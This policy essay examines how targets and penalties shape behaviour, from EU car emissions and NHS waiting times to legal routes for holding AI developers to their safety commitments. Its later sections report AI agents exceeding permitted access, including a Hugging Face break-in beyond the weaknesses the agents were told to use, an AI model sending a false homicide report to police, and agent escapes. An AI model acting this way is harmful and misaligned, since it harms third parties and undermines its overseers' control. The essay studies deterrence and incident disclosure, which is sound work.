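Emissions fell quickly at first, partly because buyers switched to diesel, and then more slowly. New cars sold in the European Union in 2008 averaged about 154 grams, so the industry as a whole had achieved about 32 grams of the promised 46-gram cut. The average includes cars from Japanese and Korean makers, whose own agreements gave them an extra year.

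The Commission had expected this and announced in early 2007 that it would legislate. The law, passed in 2009, required an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and set fines for each car sold. In the early years a manufacturer paid €5 per car for the first gram over its limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold 2 million cars would owe €90 million if it was 3 grams over and €1.42 billion if it was 10 grams over.

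The threatened law did come, but it took eleven years to pass and another six to take full effect. In practice, the consequence for carmakers of missing the 140-gram target in 2008 was a legal requirement to reach 130 grams by 2015. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early.

All these figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared them with the fuel drivers actually used. It found that real emissions were about 9% above the official figures for cars sold in 2001 and 42% above for cars sold in 2015.

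| Cars sold in | Official average | Gap | Approximate emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 g/km | 9% | 185 g/km |
| 2015 | 120 g/km | 42% | 170 g/km |

The official average fell by 50 grams, or 29%, while emissions on the road fell by only about 15 grams, or 8%. The gap widened mostly after 2009, when manufacturers had fines to avoid. They could legally prepare test cars in ways that no driver would, for example by choosing tyres and tyre pressures that reduced resistance. Some of the gap has innocent causes, such as air conditioning, which the test left out. But the fines seem to have made the official number fall faster than emissions on the road. The EU has since introduced a more realistic test and required new cars to record the fuel they use on the road.

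### Grants for English councils

In 2001 English councils began to sign Local Public Service Agreements, which offered them money for meeting targets. Revans describes the first 20 councils, three of which chose a target for raising election turnout. For each target, the agreement stated the level the council expected to reach without the agreement and a higher, "stretched" level. A council that reached the stretched level on every target earned a grant of about 2.5% of its annual budget. A council that closed at least 60% of the gap between the two levels on a target earned a proportionate share of the money for that target, and one that closed less than 60% got nothing for it.

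Suppose a council expects 53% of pupils to pass an exam anyway and promises 56%. If 55% pass, it has gained two of the three promised points and gets two thirds of the money. This design is better than most because it puts the baseline in writing. But the council has most of the information behind the forecast and a reason to set it low. If it claims to expect 51% and promises 54%, it gets two thirds of the money for reaching the 53% it expected anyway.

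The evidence on targets in local government is still fairly favourable. Boyne and Chen (2006), in *Performance Targets and Public Service Improvement*, studied exam results in 147 English education authorities from 1998 to 2003. After allowing for other differences, they found that results improved more where there was a target. They compared having a target with not having one, so the study doesn't show what the grants attached to targets added. Councils may also have picked targets where they already expected to improve.

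The agreements also covered things that are harder to count than exam passes. Boyne and Law (2005), in *Setting public service outcome targets*, found that just under half of the first-round indicators measured outcomes. *Targets Can Enhance the Impact of Partnership-Working on Social Outcomes* (Policy & Politics, 2014) reports that targets under a later version of the agreements helped local partnerships improve community cohesion between 2006 and 2008.

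Grants of this size would not tempt OpenAI or Google. A government that wanted to reward them would have to offer something they value more, such as contracts.

### England compared with Scotland and Wales

England, Scotland and Wales had much the same health policy until 1999, when Scotland and Wales gained control of their own health services. England then set an 18-month limit on waits for planned hospital treatment, to be met by March 2001, and lowered it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It backed these limits with the published star ratings and the threat of dismissal. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee, but didn't publish waiting times by hospital or threaten dismissal over them.

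*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the new regime. It subtracted the change in Scotland's share of long waits up to early 2004 from the change in England's over the same period.

| Patients waiting longer than | Extra fall in England | As a share of the 1997 level |
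|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 6 percentage points | About 20% |
| 9 months | About 4 points | About 35% |
| 12 months | 2 to 3 points | About 60% |

These are the lower estimates. With another set of Scottish data, the extra fall in waits over six months was about 9 points. The effect shrank when the economists allowed for differences in spending, staffing or the population's health, but it didn't disappear.

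A follow-up study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the English regime cut the average wait by 13 days. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of patients waited longer, it cut the wait by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, so they hadn't met the target by treating fewer people. The study found signs that hospitals took patients off the lists, temporarily or permanently, to improve their figures, but no evidence that the quality of care fell.

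England adopted three things together: targets that became stricter every year, sanctions that included the threat to managers' jobs, and attention to each hospital's results. Propper and colleagues state that their method can't separate the effects of the three. The comparison shows that the combination worked much better than a target that nobody enforced.

Scotland's figures also show that penalties don't explain every misleading report. Scottish managers did not face dismissal over these figures, but the published statistics still made waits look shorter than they were. They left out patients who had, for example, postponed an appointment or whose treatment doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002, these rules excluded 28% of the about 109,000 people waiting for treatment in Scotland. Almost nobody in the published figures waited more than a year, so Scotland seemed to be meeting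 its guarantee. Under England's counting rules, Scotland would have missed it.

According to LSE, hospital waits had fallen in England by 2002 but risen in Wales, although the two countries had broadly similar funding and goals. Welsh hospitals believed that failure would bring them extra money. In a 2013 paper comparing the two countries, Gwyn Bevan and Deborah Wilson argued that "naming and shaming" had improved English hospitals and schools.

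Evidence from schools comes closer to showing what publicity does without the threat of dismissal. Wales stopped publishing tables of schools' exam results in 2001, while England continued. Researchers at Bristol concluded that this lowered Welsh pupils' grades at 16. Publicity still wasn't the only pressure, because an English school near the bottom of a table could lose pupils and the money that came with them. Scotland later made its hospitals more accountable for targets, and its waiting times improved to match England's.

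AI developers would be harder to rank. *Performance Management and Public Service Improvement*, an evidence review by the Wales Centre for Public Policy, finds that ranking suits indicators the public accepts, such as exam results and hospital waiting times, and works best when there are enough similar organisations to compare. There are only a few frontier developers, and no measure of AI safety is nearly as widely accepted as hospital waiting times.

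### What can happen to an AI developer

The Accord has no penalty, and CNA mentions none for the December milestones. A company that missed one could expect bad press and perhaps a difficult call from the White House. But a public promise can have legal effects even when it isn't a contract. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, warns that a signatory departing from its commitments could face action for unfair or deceptive practices. A listed company could also face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors.

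Liability for deception depends on whether a company's statements were misleading, not on how dangerous its models are. A developer that monitors half its agents faces a much greater risk of liability if it claims to monitor all of them than if it says nothing. Missing a deadline isn't deceptive unless the company never meant to meet it or pretends that it did.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal rule against deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order.

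The threat of FTC action became more concrete this autumn, when the agency's inquiry into harm to consumers from AI became public on 30 September. The inquiry covers the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which had helped to investigate the companies' incidents (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026). In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of at least 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

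Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that same day, and it warned them that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force the company to change the design of its models. The warning is a kind of consequence, since it may affect what investors will pay. An inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and by early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

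Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chair, has said that reviews of the records showed the AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. On that view, the company that gave the instructions is responsible. METR and Redwood Research's account of the Hugging Face break-in does not fit that view well, because OpenAI had told its agents to use only the intended weaknesses. A case based on careless instructions might therefore fail, while one based on poor containment or misleading claims might succeed.

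State governments have gone further, and in October eight of them sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, mainly over harm to children and other vulnerable users of ChatGPT. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that they also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections into the product. The states want financial penalties and changes to its safety practices, and Arkansas also wants limits on advanced testing until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The courts haven't ruled yet, but Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over social media and teenagers, so such suits can cost far more than a typical fine.

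Two laws deal directly with AI developers' safety duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act or giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can't fine a company merely for breaking the voluntary code of practice, but it considers the company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own published safety framework.

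| Route | What triggers it | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Misleading or unfair treatment of consumers | Usually an order, then penalties for breaking it |
| State consumer protection law | Much the same | Penalties and changes that a court orders |
| Securities law | A false statement that matters to investors | Penalties, and lawsuits by shareholders |
| SB 53 | Breaking its own framework, or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
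| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act, or misinforming the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, while $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The chance of paying matters as much as the amount. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance of the maximum European fine, its expected cost is $60 million. It might still risk the fine if delaying a new model by a month would cost more.

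### What courts may come to expect

A voluntary commitment can also matter when someone harmed by an AI system sues. In a negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what other companies in the industry do is one kind of evidence. Arnold & Porter suggests that people may come to see the Accord as an industry standard in this sense. Customers could write its terms into contracts, and insurers could take it into account.

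The Accord could affect companies that never signed it. The text applies its four layers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so a victim's lawyer could ask why Amazon or Microsoft had no external auditor when six competitors had agreed that every such company should have one.

A weak standard could protect a company, which could argue that it did everything the industry considered necessary. American courts can reject that argument. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A developer whose auditor checks very little might face a similar argument. Lawyers would have to persuade a judge that a better check was obvious,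 which is harder with AI monitoring than it was with radios.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic, the company most associated with binding itself, promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped this pledge, its main one, when it replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

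Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become more dangerous. It also said that tests had shown less clearly than it had hoped whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular Risk Reports and a plan for improving safety.

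Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because companies are then most tempted to cut corners. If every developer reasons as Anthropic did, none will stop first. Chris Painter of METR saw value in the new reporting, but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is serious, since a pause by one company would do little if its competitors released equally dangerous models a few months later. But this was also true in 2023. Since then, both the chance that the company would have to keep its promise and what it stood to lose by doing so seem to have grown.

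The episode also shows how little an agreement adds when nobody enforces it. The new policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise to hold back models whose severe risks it couldn't control, but the Seoul commitments named no one to decide whether the company had broken that promise. California's law wouldn't have prevented the change either. It requires a company to follow its published framework, but lets the company change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

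Some developers still paused without the pledge. According to Grande, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that their companies had recently decided to halt the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. Those pauses may have done more good than an untested promise. However, they followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume.

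A government could answer Anthropic's objection by having each developer agree to pause in defined circumstances if the others accepted the same terms. An outside party would decide when those circumstances had arisen. Companies that signed would then no longer have to fear pausing while the other signatories continued.

### Would stronger penalties make reports less candid?

Suppose a company discovers that its agents have broken into another firm's computers. If it reports this, it pays a penalty F. If it keeps quiet, someone finds out with probability q, and the company then pays F plus an extra penalty G for hiding the incident. Reporting is cheaper on average when F < q(F + G), or G > F(1 − q)/q.

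| Penalty for the incident | Chance of discovery | Extra penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | More than $9 million |
| $10 million | 10% | More than $90 million |
| $10 million | 50% | More than $10 million |

If a government raises the penalty for incidents tenfold and the chance of discovery stays the same, it has to raise the penalty for hiding them tenfold too, or companies will have more reason to stay silent. Raising the chance of discovery also helps a great deal, which is a strong argument for outside evaluators and for protecting employees who report problems, as SB 53 does.

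The calculation leaves out the main benefit of a high penalty, which is that the company will try harder to prevent break-ins. It also leaves out a third option, which is for the company not to monitor its agents. It may then never learn about a break-in, so it has nothing to report or hide. Large penalties therefore need to be combined with a duty to look for incidents.

Recent events give a company's lawyers reasons to be cautious about what it records and discloses. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, and within two months it faced lawsuits that mention its "cyberhacking agents", as well as demands for documents about its incidents. The Indian Express says the FTC's inquiry began before the July disclosure, but a rival with similar incidents might still conclude that it should write less down. Infobae reports that a federal task force has ordered AI companies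 to report safety incidents immediately, after Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to report some. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company revealed this only months later.

Penalties can instead be heaviest for concealment and delay. The US Environmental Protection Agency has had such a policy since the 1990s. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It still has to give up any money it saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and cases that caused serious harm.

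An agreement with AI developers could copy much of this. A company that reported an escape within three days and handed over its records would face no penalty for that incident, though its victims could still sue. The company would lose this protection if the same fault recurred, because otherwise it could treat each report as permission to carry on. Honest mistakes in published figures would need similar protection, because without it a careful lawyer would advise publishing none. SB 53 already exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

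Outside evaluators also need protection. METR may be part of the FTC inquiry simply because it holds useful records, and its inclusion doesn't mean that anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. But a small nonprofit can't answer 50 pages of questions as easily as OpenAI can. If frank reports about developers tend to bring such demands, other evaluators may choose safer subjects.
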